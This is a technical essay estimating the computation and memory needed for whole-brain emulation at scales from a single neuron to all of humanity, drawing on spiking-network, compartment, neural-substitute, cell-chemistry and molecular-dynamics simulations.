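The Digital Brain and CerebroSim have as many neurons as a human brain, but neither emulates a person's brain. Both use point neurons, which can't represent separate calculations in different branches of a cell, and neither includes synaptic learning. Feng and colleagues left learning out because they considered the biological evidence insufficient to set its parameters across a whole brain. The Digital Brain also has no delays between neurons, although Lu and colleagues acknowledge that delays and learning could substantially change how the network behaves.

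The wiring is a more basic problem. A block in either model contains several million neurons on average, and the scans don't show which of them are connected. The programs choose the connections at random, using probabilities derived from the scans. Two people with similar scans could therefore get nearly interchangeable models, even if only one of them speaks Polish.

The Digital Brain reproduces some measurements of Feng's brain. While he rested, the average correlation between the simulated and recorded blood-oxygen signals was 0.93. But Lu and colleagues had adjusted the model's parameters to match those same signals, so the correlation mainly shows that the fitting worked. They fitted a model of 200 million neurons, then transferred the parameters to the large one. If a model with 430 times fewer neurons can match the scan, a match isn't evidence that the 86-billion-neuron model is wired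 correctly.

A test with pictures is more informative. Feng rated how pleasant he found 30 images while in the scanner. Lu and colleagues inferred the model's input from activity in his primary visual cortex and let the model generate the activity elsewhere. The correlation between simulated and real activity averaged 0.53 across the brain, and ratings predicted from the simulated activity had a correlation of 0.575 with his real ones. This is some evidence that the large-scale connections carry useful information, but again only at the level of millions of neurons.

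CerebroSim has not passed a comparable test. Feng and colleagues show spikes from 5,638 neurons under normal and epileptic conditions and mention an "apparent mismatch" between the output of spiking simulations and brain scans.

Random wiring also reduces the memory a simulation needs. In CerebroSim, connections never change, so the program can discard them and generate them again when the neuron next fires. It seeds a random number generator with a number derived from the neuron's identity, which produces the same targets, strengths and delays every time. Izhikevich used a similar method when he ran out of computer memory. In a test on 0.78 percent of the brain's regions, regeneration and a more compact index together cut memory use to 21.8 percent of its previous level. The extra arithmetic added almost no time, presumably because so much of the processors' capacity was idle.

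An emulation of an actual person could not use this method, because no short seed will reproduce the connections that someone has formed over a lifetime. The computer would have to store them. It would also have to store the connections of a model that starts with random wiring and then learns, because its synapses soon differ from the ones the generator would produce.

At 8 bytes per synapse, one person's 10^14 synapses would take up 800 terabytes, and those of 8.3 billion people would take up 6.6×10^24 bytes. The fastest memory on the LineShine nodes that ran CerebroSim totals about 1,200 terabytes, so one person's synapses would just fit. If a brain has 10^15 synapses, they would need 8,000 terabytes, and most would have to be stored in slower memory. Memory access already limits the simulation's speed, so this would probably slow it further, even though the number of operations per synapse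 would be unchanged.

The Digital Brain is closer to what an emulation would require in that it seems to store information about individual synapses. Golosio and colleagues say it stores none, but that appears to be a misunderstanding, because Lu and colleagues describe tables that list the source neuron, type and weight of each connection. The values are random, but the program could presumably read real ones in the same way if anyone had them.

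### Updating every synapse or only the active ones

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the computing power needed for two kinds of spiking model. The simpler one has integrate-and-fire neurons, and synapses whose effect rises and fades after each spike. The more complex one has Hodgkin-Huxley neurons with five compartments each, and synapses that become temporarily stronger or weaker with use. For each model, they consider time-stepped updates, typically every 0.1 milliseconds, and event-driven updates. In the event-driven version of the more complex model, the synapses are updated only when spikes occur, but the neurons are still updated at every time step because their voltages and channels change continuously.

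On the report's website, Zanichelli and colleagues give a single figure of 10^19 FLOP/s for a human brain, without breaking it down by model. They put the memory at 1,000 to 3,000 terabytes per brain, or 8.3×10^24 to 2.5×10^25 bytes for humanity. CerebroSim provides some support for the memory estimate, since Feng and colleagues needed at least 4,608 nodes to fit the whole brain, and those nodes have about 2,700 terabytes of memory in total.

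The table compares the four cases using a simplified calculation that assumes 10^14 synapses, ten operations per synapse update and one spike per synapse per second. Simulating the neurons takes 3.4×10^15 FLOP/s in the simpler model and 4.3×10^17 FLOP/s in the more complex one.

| Neurons | Synapse updates | FLOP/s, one brain | FLOP/s, humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | Every 0.1 milliseconds | 1.0×10^19 | 8.3×10^28 |
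| Integrate-and-fire | When a spike arrives | 4.4×10^15 | 3.7×10^25 |
| Five compartments | Every 0.1 milliseconds | 1.0×10^19 | 8.7×10^28 |
| Five compartments | When a spike arrives | 4.3×10^17 | 3.6×10^27 |

If the program updates every synapse at every step, the synapses take up nearly all the computation, so the choice between simple and complex neurons hardly changes the total. This may be why the website can give one figure for human scale. With event-driven synapses, the choice of neuron model changes the total by a factor of about 100.

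Event-driven updates reduce the computation about 2,300-fold for the simpler model but only 24-fold for the more complex one. Zanichelli and colleagues report a reduction of several orders of magnitude in both cases, so they probably assume more synapses or more operations per update. With 10^15 synapses, for example, the reduction for the more complex model would be about 230-fold.

The time-stepped figure of 10^19 FLOP/s is ten times the roadmap's printed estimate for spiking neurons. It is close to the 8.2×10^18 FLOP/s for a real-time Digital Brain only by coincidence. The Digital Brain doesn't update each synapse at every step, and its figure is high because its GPUs use so little of their capacity. If a time-stepped program also achieved only 1.1 percent of peak performance, it would need a machine with a peak of 9×10^20 FLOP/s for one brain, or 7.5×10^30 for humanity. It might do better,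 because it would read the synapses in a regular order instead of jumping around in memory. Five-compartment neurons should also use the hardware more efficiently, since they need more arithmetic for each number read.

Some chips are designed for event-driven updates. Intel's Hala Point system, which uses such chips, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. About 75 of these systems would have as many neurons as a human brain, but reaching 10^14 synapses would take about 780. GPUs are less suited to event-driven updates, and Zanichelli and colleagues note that most GPU simulation software still lacks the basic functions this method requires.

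Neither model includes the long-term changes in synapses that are thought to underlie memory, so an emulation based on either could not form new memories. If learning takes 100 operations each time a spike arrives, which is Carlsmith's upper figure, 10^14 synapses need another 10^16 FLOP/s, or 8.3×10^25 for humanity. This would more than triple the total for the event-driven model with simple neurons, but add only about 2 percent to the total for the model with five-compartment neurons. If the learning rule had to update every synapse at every time step, the event-driven model would lose most of its saving in computation.

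## Models of neurons with branches: the mouse cortex and deep-network substitutes

Point neurons leave out the dendrites, branches up to hundreds of micrometres long where inputs can affect one another before they reach the cell body. If an emulation has to reproduce these effects, the total for humanity could rise from about 4×10^25 FLOP/s, the figure for event-driven point neurons, to about 2×10^31 FLOP/s. The higher figure comes from two different sources, a 2025 simulation of a mouse's cortex and a deep network that imitates a single neuron. Smaller networks have since matched the deep network's accuracy with as little as a thousandth of the arithmetic.

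### What happens in the branches

When two synapses sit close together on a thin branch, their combined effect is smaller than the sum of their separate effects. The current through a synapse depends on the voltage inside the branch, and the first input changes that voltage so that less current flows through the second synapse. If the synapses were on separate branches, their effects would add up almost perfectly.

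Other mechanisms have the opposite effect. NMDA receptors, which occur at many of the synapses that excite a neuron, pass much current only if a chemical signal has arrived and the nearby voltage is already high. Several inputs that reach one branch at nearly the same time can therefore set off an NMDA spike, a local surge larger than the sum of their separate effects. The same inputs scattered over the whole cell might do very little. A point neuron can't capture this difference because it doesn't represent where inputs arrive.

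Pyramidal neurons are the main type of excitatory cell in the cortex. In some human pyramidal neurons, a dendrite fires in response to input X or input Y but not to both together, according to *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, a review of models of these cells. A unit that sums its inputs and applies one threshold can't do this, because if X alone and Y alone are each enough to cross the threshold, the two together must be enough as well.

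It is less clear how much this matters for behaviour. Carlsmith notes that many of the results come from tissue in a dish, and that some effects may need particular patterns of input. But he also cites Moore and colleagues, who found that dendrites in living animals spiked five times as often as cell bodies during deep sleep and ten times as often during exploration. Spikes use a lot of energy, so dendritic spikes presumably do something useful.

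Useful computation in a branch could still take little computing power to copy. In one locust neuron that helps the animal avoid collisions, the dendrites and cell body seem to carry out logarithms, additions and multiplications through the physics of the membrane. A program could do the same calculations in a few operations. But for most neurons in a human brain, nobody knows what the calculations are, so a modeller has to simulate the membrane or find a substitute by trial and error.

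### What one compartment costs

A compartment model simulates the membrane. At each time step, the program calculates how the voltage V in each compartment changes:

C × dV/dt = current from neighbouring compartments + current through ion channels + current through synapses,

where C is the capacitance of that piece of membrane. Each current is a conductance (how easily charge flows) multiplied by a voltage difference. The conductance of an ion channel depends on how many of its gates are open, and that depends on the voltage, so the program also has to update the gates. This is why a detailed neuron needs short time steps: voltage and gates keep changing each other.

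A Hodgkin-Huxley compartment takes about 120 operations per step of 0.1 milliseconds. A passive compartment has no gates, so it takes only about ten. With two neighbours and a steady leak through the membrane, it has three currents to calculate, at two operations each, and adding them up and updating the voltage takes about four more. At ten steps per millisecond, that comes to about 100 operations per millisecond.

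A neuron with 300 compartments would therefore take 3.6×10^8 FLOP/s if all of them had gated channels, and about 3×10^7 if nearly all were passive. For humanity, the totals are 2.6×10^29 and 2.1×10^28 FLOP/s, excluding synapses. The number of compartments a cell needs depends on its shape and electrical properties, and the widely used simulation program NEURON can choose it automatically.

### The mouse cortex on Fugaku

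The largest simulation of this kind ran on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer with 158,976 nodes. Rin Kuriyama, Kaaya Akira and colleagues simulated the whole cortex of a mouse, with 9 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. Tadashi Yamazaki's group in Tokyo worked with Anton Arkhipov's group at the Allen Institute in Seattle, which supplied the data on cells and connections, according to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025).

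Arkhipov told GeekWire that each neuron was a tree of "hundreds of compartments", and that simulating one second of brain time took no more than 32 seconds. He called this impressive for such a large system, since slowdown factors in the thousands are not uncommon even for much smaller models with this much detail.

Feng and colleagues credit the simulation with an estimated 7.31×10^15 FLOP/s on 145,728 nodes. That is about 1.5 percent of those nodes' theoretical peak, not far from the 1.1 percent their own CerebroSim achieved. If the speed and the slowdown factor describe the same run, the cost per neuron follows:

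7.31×10^15 × 32 ÷ 9 million ≈ 2.6×10^10 operations per second of brain time.

That makes 2.2×10^21 FLOP/s for 86 billion neurons and 1.9×10^31 FLOP/s for 8.3 billion people. But Feng and colleagues also mention tests on more than 150,000 nodes, and GeekWire describes the 32-second result as a full-scale run, so the two numbers may come from slightly different runs. The node counts differ by less than 10 percent, which hardly matters at this scale.

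A simple count of operations gives a figure about 80 times lower than 2.6×10^10 FLOP/s per neuron. The simulation has about 2,900 synapses per neuron. If each takes ten operations every 0.1 milliseconds, the synapses need 2.9×10^8 FLOP/s per neuron, and 300 mostly passive compartments add only about a tenth of that, for a total of 3.2×10^8. Shorter time steps and extra types of ion channel would account for part of the gap. Fugaku's processors also work on several numbers at once, and an estimate of their speed may include slots that held no useful data. The higher figure is therefore better read as the work this program did on this machine than as the work the equations require.

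### From a mouse to a person

Multiplying by 86 billion treats every neuron in the human brain as a mouse cortical neuron. Four in five human neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are granule cells, which are tiny, have only a few short dendrites, and would need far fewer than hundreds of compartments. If only the 16 billion neurons of the cortex need as much computation as the simulated ones, the figure for a brain falls to 4.2×10^20 FLOP/s. Even at a million operations a second each, the remaining 70 billion would add less than a thousandth. Arkhipov's higher count of 21 billion cortical neurons would give 5.5×10^20 FLOP/s.

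Human cortical neurons are also larger than mouse neurons and have more synapses, about 10,000 each compared with 2,900 in the simulation. If the computation grew in proportion to the synapses, the figure for the cortex would rise by a factor of 3.5, to about 1.4×10^21, cancelling most of the saving from the cerebellum.

| Basis for scaling up the Fugaku simulation | FLOP/s, one brain | FLOP/s, humanity |
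|---|---|---|
| Simple count of operations, 86 billion neurons | 2.8×10^19 | 2.3×10^29 |
| Estimated operations, 16 billion cortical neurons | 4.2×10^20 | 3.5×10^30 |
| Estimated operations, 86 billion neurons | 2.2×10^21 | 1.9×10^31 |
| Peak of the nodes used, 86 billion neurons | 1.5×10^23 | 1.2×10^33 |

The last row is the one to use for buying hardware like Fugaku's, and it assumes that the program would speed up perfectly on a larger machine. Arkhipov expects that a model of a macaque's whole brain, with 6 billion neurons, would fit in Fugaku's memory. At the speed of the mouse simulation, however, simulating one second of the macaque's life would take about six hours. Simulating one second of a human's would take three and a half days, if the model fitted.

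The simulated neurons are less detailed than the compartment count suggests. The University of Electro-Communications' *世界で最も精緻な仮想脳シミュレーションの一つが脳研究のあり方を変えようとする* (2025) describes current spreading through each cell, changes in calcium, and 15 kinds of ion channel that open and close. But Neulite's *Publication* page confirms that the simulation used the perisomatic model, in which the main ion channels sit around the cell body. The Allen Institute's "all-active" models also have gated channels in the dendrites.

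Neulite's *Specifications and Limitations* lists further simplifications. A short artificial stub replaces the axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's output. Synapses are placed at random on the target cell, and each one's effect rises and fades along a fixed curve. That seems to rule out NMDA receptors, whose current depends on the local voltage. So the simulation computes hundreds of compartments but leaves out much of what might make them useful. An all-active version with realistic synapses would need more operations per compartment.

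The model also leaves out learning and neuromodulators, which are chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond. Arkhipov stressed that running such a simulation does not prove that it is complete or accurate.

### A deep network in place of a neuron

Simulating every compartment may be unnecessary if a simpler program turns the same inputs into the same spikes. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) set out to find how large that program would have to be. They fed random spikes through 1,278 input channels into a detailed compartment model of one pyramidal neuron from layer 5 of the cortex, and recorded its voltage and output spikes. They then trained artificial neural networks to predict both from the inputs, millisecond by millisecond.

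The network that succeeded had seven layers with 128 channels in each. It explained 94.6 percent of the variation in the cell body's voltage, with a typical error of 0.71 millivolts. Its AUC for predicting spikes was 0.9911. AUC is the probability that the network predicts a higher chance of a spike in a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike than in one without. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

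The score makes the model look more accurate than it is, because spikes are rare. If the neuron fires once a second, 999 of every 1,000 milliseconds have no spike, and at an AUC of 0.991 the model will on average rate about nine of them as more likely to contain a spike than the millisecond that does. Many of those nine may well be next to the true spike, which would be a small timing error that an emulation might or might not tolerate.

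The network's size matters less to the total than the number of operations it performs. It computes a new forecast every millisecond from a window of recent activity, and Carlsmith worked out the cost layer by layer:

- first layer: 1,278 inputs × 35 time steps × 128 channels = 5.7 million multiplications;
- six further layers: 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 = 3.4 million.

Counting an addition for each multiplication and rounding up gives 2×10^10 FLOP/s per neuron. Carlsmith multiplied this by 10^11 neurons and got 2×10^21 FLOP/s for a brain, which is 1.7×10^31 for humanity. The Fugaku figure is almost the same, but only by chance, because it comes from a program that simulates mostly passive branches in great detail, while Carlsmith's is for a network that doesn't represent branches at all.

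Beniaguev and colleagues traced the need for depth to the NMDA receptors. When they removed these from the detailed model, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough. In an earlier version, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2019) reported that one unit could reproduce an integrate-and-fire neuron. These results are the best part of the evidence, because they show that the method produces small networks for simple neurons and a deep one only when the branches can interact strongly.

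Depth is a poor guide to computing power, though, because most of the seven-layer network's operations are in the first layer. A network with one hidden layer that took the same 35 time steps as input would still need 1.1×10^10 FLOP/s, more than half as much as the deep one, even though the neuron it replaces is much simpler. Emulating humanity with such networks would take 8×10^30 FLOP/s.

Some of the arithmetic is easy to avoid. An event-driven program would do the first layer's arithmetic only when a spike arrives. At one spike a second per input, the first layer would need almost no computation, and the total for humanity would fall to 4.9×10^30. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, a later study of dendrites, notes that the original network's accuracy had nearly levelled off at four layers. Dropping the other three would halve the total again, to 2.5×10^30.

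The same study trained its own version of the network, with 31 million parameters (adjustable numbers) instead of the original's 9.2 million, and time steps of 0.2 milliseconds instead of one. If the program used every parameter at every step, it would need 3.1×10^11 FLOP/s per neuron, or 2.2×10^32 for humanity. The seventeenfold increase over the original comes from how the modellers set up the network and is little evidence about the neuron itself.

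### Smaller substitutes

Modellers had been using small networks for the same purpose for years. In 2003, Poirazi and colleagues represented a pyramidal neuron as a two-layer network, in which each dendrite applies its own threshold-like function to its inputs and the cell body does the same to the dendrites' outputs. According to Carlsmith's summary, the two-layer network explained 94 percent of the variation in a detailed model's output, compared with 82 percent for a one-layer network.

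Such a model takes very little computing power. According to the review of human pyramidal neurons, about 25 branches of an upper-layer cell can produce NMDA spikes independently, compared with 14 in a rat. Carlsmith allows about 11 operations for each branch's function. At one update per millisecond, 25 branches take 2.8×10^5 FLOP/s, or 2.0×10^26 for humanity, not counting the synapses. That is less than five Hodgkin-Huxley compartments would take. But the early two-layer models predicted average firing rates, as *Dendrites and Efficiency* points out, whereas Beniaguev and colleagues wanted to predict the timing of each spike.

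Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) directly challenged the need for such a large network in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*. They suspected that the network needed millions of parameters because it was the wrong type. It has no memory, so it must go back over a window of past inputs every millisecond, whereas a neuron's voltage and chemistry carry the effects of earlier inputs forward.

Their Expressive Leaky Memory neuron, or ELM, does this with a set of "memory units". At each millisecond:

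1. every synapse has a trace that jumps when a spike arrives and then fades;
2. a small network with one hidden layer combines the traces with the current contents of the memory units;
3. the result changes the memory units, each of which also fades at its own learned rate;
4. a weighted sum of the memory units gives the forecast for a spike and for the voltage.

Spieler and colleagues tested the ELM neuron on the data from the original study. It reached the same AUC of 0.991 with about 53,000 parameters. A second version, Branch-ELM, first adds up the inputs from neighbouring synapses as if they shared a branch, and needed only about 8,000. An LSTM, a standard type of network with memory, needed 266,000. Much of the reduction in parameters therefore comes from having a memory.

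The table uses Carlsmith's assumption that each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, and applies the result to all 86 billion neurons.

| Substitute for one neuron | Parameters | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s, one brain | FLOP/s, humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, 25 branches, synapses left out | not counted | 2.8×10^5 | 2.4×10^16 | 2.0×10^26 |
| Branch-ELM | 8,000 | 1.6×10^7 | 1.4×10^18 | 1.1×10^28 |
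| ELM | 53,000 | 1.1×10^8 | 9.1×10^18 | 7.6×10^28 |
| LSTM | 266,000 | 5.3×10^8 | 4.6×10^19 | 3.8×10^29 |
| Seven-layer network | 9.2 million | 1.8×10^10 | 1.6×10^21 | 1.3×10^31 |

The models in the four lower rows are about equally accurate on the same neuron, but their totals differ by a factor of more than 1,000. If only cortical neurons need this kind of substitute, every total falls to about a fifth of its value.

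The savings may be smaller for human cells with more inputs. In an ELM with 20 memory units and 40 hidden units, the weights from the 1,278 inputs make up about 51,000 of the 53,000 parameters. The same model with 10,000 inputs would have about 400,000 parameters, which would bring the total for humanity to 5.7×10^29 FLOP/s. Branch-ELM should grow more slowly, because an extra synapse on an existing branch adds only one weight. Spieler and colleagues did not test either version on a neuron with that many inputs.

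### Human neurons compared with rat neurons

These tests used a model of a rat neuron. Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues extended the method to human cells in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, a preprint that led to a 2026 journal paper. They had networks of one fixed size imitate different neurons, and treated a worse fit as a sign of a more complex neuron. They concluded that human pyramidal neurons are significantly more complex than those of rats, mainly because of differences in their dendrites.

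The data for the 2026 paper, in Aizenbud and colleagues' *FCI neuron TCNs*, cover 12 human and 12 rat neuron models and a network with three layers. Their "functional complexity index" is

log10(1000 × (1 − AUC)) ÷ 2,

which is 0 for an AUC of 0.999 and 1 for an AUC of 0.9. The rat neurons score from 0.19 to 0.25 and the human ones from 0.31 to 0.43, so the two groups do not overlap. Averaging the scores and converting them back gives an AUC of about 0.997 for rats and 0.994 for humans. For a neuron that fires once a second, that means about three silent milliseconds ranked above a real spike in the rat, and six in the human.

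This clear difference can't be converted into FLOP/s, because each network performs the same number of operations whichever neuron it imitates. Matching the rat's accuracy on a human cell would take a larger or better network, but we can't work out from the index how much larger. If the error is twice as high, the extra computation needed could be anything from 10 percent to 100 times.

A saved copy of one of these networks takes up 59 megabytes at four bytes per number, so the network has roughly 15 million parameters, more than the seven-layer original. At one forecast per millisecond, running it would take about 3×10^10 FLOP/s per neuron and 2.1×10^31 FLOP/s for humanity. An ELM trained on the same human cells might well do the same task with far less computing power.

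For all 24 neurons, a network with only three layers also passes the 0.991 mark that counted as good enough in the earlier studies. The comparison is not quite fair, because Aizenbud and colleagues used a different test set and, judging by the file names, gave the dendrites passive membranes. NMDA receptors at the synapses can still make inputs interact, but the neuron models lack gated channels along the branches, such as those behind the either-or response to X and Y. Adding them could make both the human and the rat neurons harder to imitate.

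### Complex neuron or unsuitable network?

Some neuroscientists took the seven-layer result as evidence that single neurons are powerful computers. Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron* (2021) placed it within a growing consensus that dendritic computation is powerful. Spieler and colleagues' results suggest that the network's size came mostly from its design. Both views can be partly right because they answer different questions.

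The ELM results support the view that the neuron is much more than a point neuron. Spieler and colleagues needed 10 to 20 memory units for accurate predictions, far more variables than simple neuron models have. Accuracy fell significantly when they removed the hidden layer, which had let inputs interact in complicated ways. Even Branch-ELM takes at least 400 times as many operations as an integrate-and-fire neuron without its synapses.

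But they also show that the large network was a poor estimate of the computation required. Beniaguev and colleagues had called its size an upper bound and allowed that a much smaller network might exist. There was reason to expect one, because the seven-layer network performs nearly 40 times as much arithmetic as the compartment model it replaces. By the simple count of operations, that model takes about 5×10^8 FLOP/s with 300 active compartments and 1,278 synapses.

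The network can run faster than the compartment model even though it needs more FLOP/s, because graphics chips do its large, regular multiplications very efficiently, while the compartment model works through many small steps in sequence. A summary of the preprint *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* on the forum of the research company Numenta gives the network's speed as about 2,000 times that of the compartment model. The network could therefore be the better choice for someone with many GPUs. *A faster way to model neuronal circuitry* (Davison and Appukuttan, 2022) discusses similar networks as a way to simulate large circuits quickly.

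Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a more direct test of a neuron's computational power: teaching a real neuron to do something their network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the high estimates. Paul Christiano told Carlsmith he was very sceptical that a single cortical neuron could do it. Failure would be weaker evidence against the high estimates, because an emulation has to reproduce what the neuron does even if it isn't useful.

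The total should be based on the smallest network that is accurate enough. Present evidence suggests that emulating detailed cortical neurons would take around 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP/s per brain, or 10^28 to 10^29 for humanity. The figure of 10^31 seems to result from an inefficient method. I would not treat even the lower figures as firm, partly because they rest on one neuron model and one kind of test.

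All these networks imitate a model of a neuron rather than a real one. Shaul Druckmann, a neuroscientist Carlsmith consulted, doubted that the usual compartment models capture everything a neuron does. Nobody can yet measure the full pattern of inputs that reaches a neuron's dendrites in a living brain, so the studies used artificial ones. Random inputs seldom arrive in the tight clusters on one branch that set off the strongest interactions. A network could therefore score well in the tests and fail on the inputs that matter most. But lifelike inputs might also make a neuron easier to imitate. Ujfalussy and colleagues predicted the voltage of a different pyramidal cell with over 90 percent accuracy, using a single nonlinear function for all the dendrites together.

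Storage could be a larger obstacle than arithmetic. Every neuron has its own shape, and if each needed its own seven-layer network, one person's parameters would take 3.2×10^18 bytes, at four bytes per parameter. All the world's digital storage in 2025 would hold the parameters for about 5,000 people. With Branch-ELM, emulating one person would require about 2.8×10^15 bytes, close to what the spiking models use. Neurons of the same type might share most of their parameters, which would reduce both figures.

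None of the substitutes learns the way a neuron does. Their parameters are fixed after training, but an emulated person would need synapses that keep changing. In a real dendrite, whether a synapse grows stronger can depend on the voltage and calcium right beside it. A compartment model already calculates the local voltage, so a learning rule can use it. An ELM's memory units don't correspond to particular places in the cell, so a modeller would have to add the missing local signals, which would take more computation.

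## Models of the brain's chemistry and molecules

An emulation that learns has to include at least some of the chemistry that changes synapses. The best measured computer model of extensive chemistry is a simulated bacterium. Scaling up its hardware by volume gives a peak of about 10^32 FLOP/s for a human brain and 10^42 for humanity. Simulating every atom would take about 10^45 FLOP/s for a brain, 100 times the roadmap's highest estimate, and 10^55 for humanity. Both methods probably use far more computing power than an emulation needs, because most molecules affect the brain only through their numbers and how often they react.

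### Counting molecules and moving atoms

A chemical model keeps count of the molecules of each type. If molecules A and B combine to make C, the program calculates

expected reactions in a time step = k × (number of A) × (number of B) × length of the step,

where k is a rate taken from experiments. With millions of molecules, it can simply subtract the expected number. With only a few, it draws a random number to decide whether a reaction happens at all. The simplest models assume that everything in the cell is well mixed. Spatial models divide the cell into tiny cubes and also let molecules wander from one cube to the next.

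Molecular dynamics simulates individual atoms. At each time step, the program calculates the force on every atom from the positions of the others, then updates the atom's velocity and moves it. Adams, Batson and colleagues (2021), in *The Anton 3 ASIC*, give the usual time step as a few femtoseconds, or millionths of a billionth of a second. The step has to be this short because some bonded atoms vibrate about once every ten femtoseconds.

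Other methods fall in between. *Recent advances in modeling and simulation of biological phenomena* (2026) describes models that group atoms into beads to simulate larger systems for longer, and models that treat each protein as a rigid body.

### A simulated bacterium

JCVI-syn3A is a bacterium that researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute stripped down to 493 genes, not many more than it needs to grow and divide. Zan Luthey-Schulten's group at the University of Illinois has simulated it in increasing detail.

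Thornburg, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental behaviors emerge from simulations of a living minimal cell*, simulated a cell with a radius of 200 nanometres, containing about 77,000 proteins and 503 ribosomes, the machines that build proteins. Their spatial model had more than 7,200 reactions. It used averages for metabolism, where molecules are plentiful, and random events for genes and their products, where there may be only one or two copies. Simulating 20 minutes of the cell's life took eight hours on one V100 chip. The group stopped at 20 minutes because of the computing time, before the cell had grown much or copied its DNA.

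Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues simulated the whole life cycle of a genetically minimal cell, including growth, DNA copying and division (*Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, 2026). Simulating one 105-minute cycle took six days (Yates, *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*, 2026). The group ran 50 cells on two GPUs each, using 15,000 GPU-hours in total (Science and Technology Center for Quantitative Cell Biology, *QCB team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*, 2026).

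A 2012 model of the bacterium *Mycoplasma genitalium* needed much less computing power. It had 28 modules for processes such as metabolism and DNA repair. The modules ran separately for each second of cell time, then exchanged results. Simulating one cell division took ten hours on a 128-core cluster, about as long as the living cell takes to divide, according to *Genome-Scale Reconstruction of Microbial Dynamic Phenotype*.

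| Model | What it covers | Hardware | Computer time per minute of cell life |
|---|---|---|---|
| *M. genitalium* (2012) | One division, 28 modules | 128-core cluster | About 1 minute |
| JCVI-syn3A (2022) | First 20 minutes, with positions | One V100 | 24 minutes |
| JCVI-syn3A (2026) | Full cycle, with positions, growth and division | Two GPUs | 82 minutes |

Tracking the positions of molecules takes a lot of computing power because molecules move quickly. A protein that diffuses at one square micrometre per second crosses a 10-nanometre cube in about 20 microseconds, so a spatial model may have to update the protein's position tens of thousands of times a second.

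The 2026 model reproduces the cell's cycle to within two minutes on average. It also matches measured ribosome counts and the lifetimes of the messenger molecules that carry instructions from genes. Some of this agreement comes from the inputs, since the group used fluorescence images to constrain the cell's growth. Still, a model that averages over the motion of atoms can evidently reproduce much of a cell's behaviour.

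### From a bacterium to a brain

A sphere with a radius of 200 nanometres has a volume of 0.034 cubic micrometres. A brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres is 3.6×10^16 times as large. The three simulations can be scaled up to a brain by multiplying this number by the hardware needed to run one cell in real time.

That is 24 V100s for the 2022 model and about 165 GPUs for the 2026 model. A V100 has a peak of about 1.5×10^13 FLOP/s in ordinary single precision. The 10^14 FLOP/s usually quoted for it applies to the low-precision arithmetic of neural networks. For the 2026 model, the group used the Delta supercomputer, which has many Nvidia A100s, each with a single-precision peak of 1.95×10^13 FLOP/s. The table is based on the assumptions that the GPUs were A100s and that the program's speed would increase in proportion to the number of GPUs.

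The 2012 figures assume 10^10 FLOP/s per core and a cell about the size of JCVI-syn3A. The lower figure applies if one core can simulate a cell in ten hours, and the higher figure applies if that takes all 128 cores.

| Basis | FLOP/s, one cell | FLOP/s, one brain | FLOP/s, humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| *M. genitalium* (2012) | 10^10 to 1.3×10^12 | 3.6×10^26 to 4.6×10^28 | 3.0×10^36 to 3.8×10^38 |
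| JCVI-syn3A (2022) | 3.6×10^14 | 1.3×10^31 | 1.1×10^41 |
| JCVI-syn3A (2026) | 3.2×10^15 | 1.1×10^32 | 9.5×10^41 |

The roadmap's estimates for levels 6 to 9, which cover the brain's chemistry, run from 10^25 to 10^30 FLOP/s. The 2012 model is within that range, and the two spatial models are above it. The comparison is fairly close because the roadmap divides the brain into 10^16 compartments of about 0.12 cubic micrometres, each less than four times the volume of the bacterium. But the roadmap's figures are for arithmetic performed, while the table's are for the hardware's peak speed. If the 2026 program used 1 percent of that peak, as large spiking models do, it would perform about 10^30 FLOP/s for a brain, the same as level 9.

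Scaling from a bacterium to a brain by volume is crude. About a fifth of the brain's volume is fluid between the cells, and JCVI-syn3A spends much of its life copying its DNA, which hardly any neurons in an adult brain do. In the 2026 model, simulating this copying nearly doubled the running time until the group ran it on a separate GPU.

The bacterium also has more chemical activity per unit volume than the brain. Thornburg and colleagues calculate that it can make at most 45,000 molecules of ATP, the cell's main energy carrier, per second. Enough of these bacteria to fill a brain's volume would make up to 1.6×10^21 per second, while a brain running on 20 watts can use only about 2×10^20. By this measure, the bacterium has up to eight times as much chemical activity in the same volume, so scaling it up would give too high a figure.

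On the other hand, human chemistry is more varied. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an estimate of 650,000 interactions between human proteins, about 90 times the number of reactions in the 2022 model. More types of reaction don't necessarily mean more reactions per second, but someone has to measure the rate of each type. Even in JCVI-syn3A, the functions of a fifth of the protein-coding genes are unclear, and the group had to estimate many of the model's starting concentrations from other bacteria.

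### Every atom

The brain is mostly water, which has about 10^23 atoms per cubic centimetre, so a brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres contains about 10^26 atoms. A simulation with steps of one femtosecond has to update each atom 10^15 times per second of brain time.

Most of the work in an update is calculating the forces between nearby atoms. Programs typically do this for pairs up to about a nanometre apart and handle longer distances with a cheaper method. Within a nanometre, an atom has about 400 neighbours. Each pair needs only one calculation for both atoms, so this makes 200 pairs per atom. At about 50 operations per pair, for the distance, the electrical force and the short-range attraction and repulsion, one update takes 10^4 operations:

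10^26 atoms × 10^15 steps per second × 10^4 operations = 10^45 FLOP/s.

Emulating every atom would take 10^45 FLOP/s for one brain and 8.3×10^54 FLOP/s for humanity. The figure for one brain is 100 times the roadmap's 10^43 because the roadmap counts 10^25 molecules instead of 10^26 atoms and allows 1,000 operations for each molecule.

D. E. Shaw Research built the Anton 3 supercomputer only for molecular dynamics. Shaw and Moraes (2021) report in *Anton 3* that 512 of its chips can simulate 100 microseconds of a million atoms' motion in a day. At that rate, simulating one second of that motion would take 27 years.

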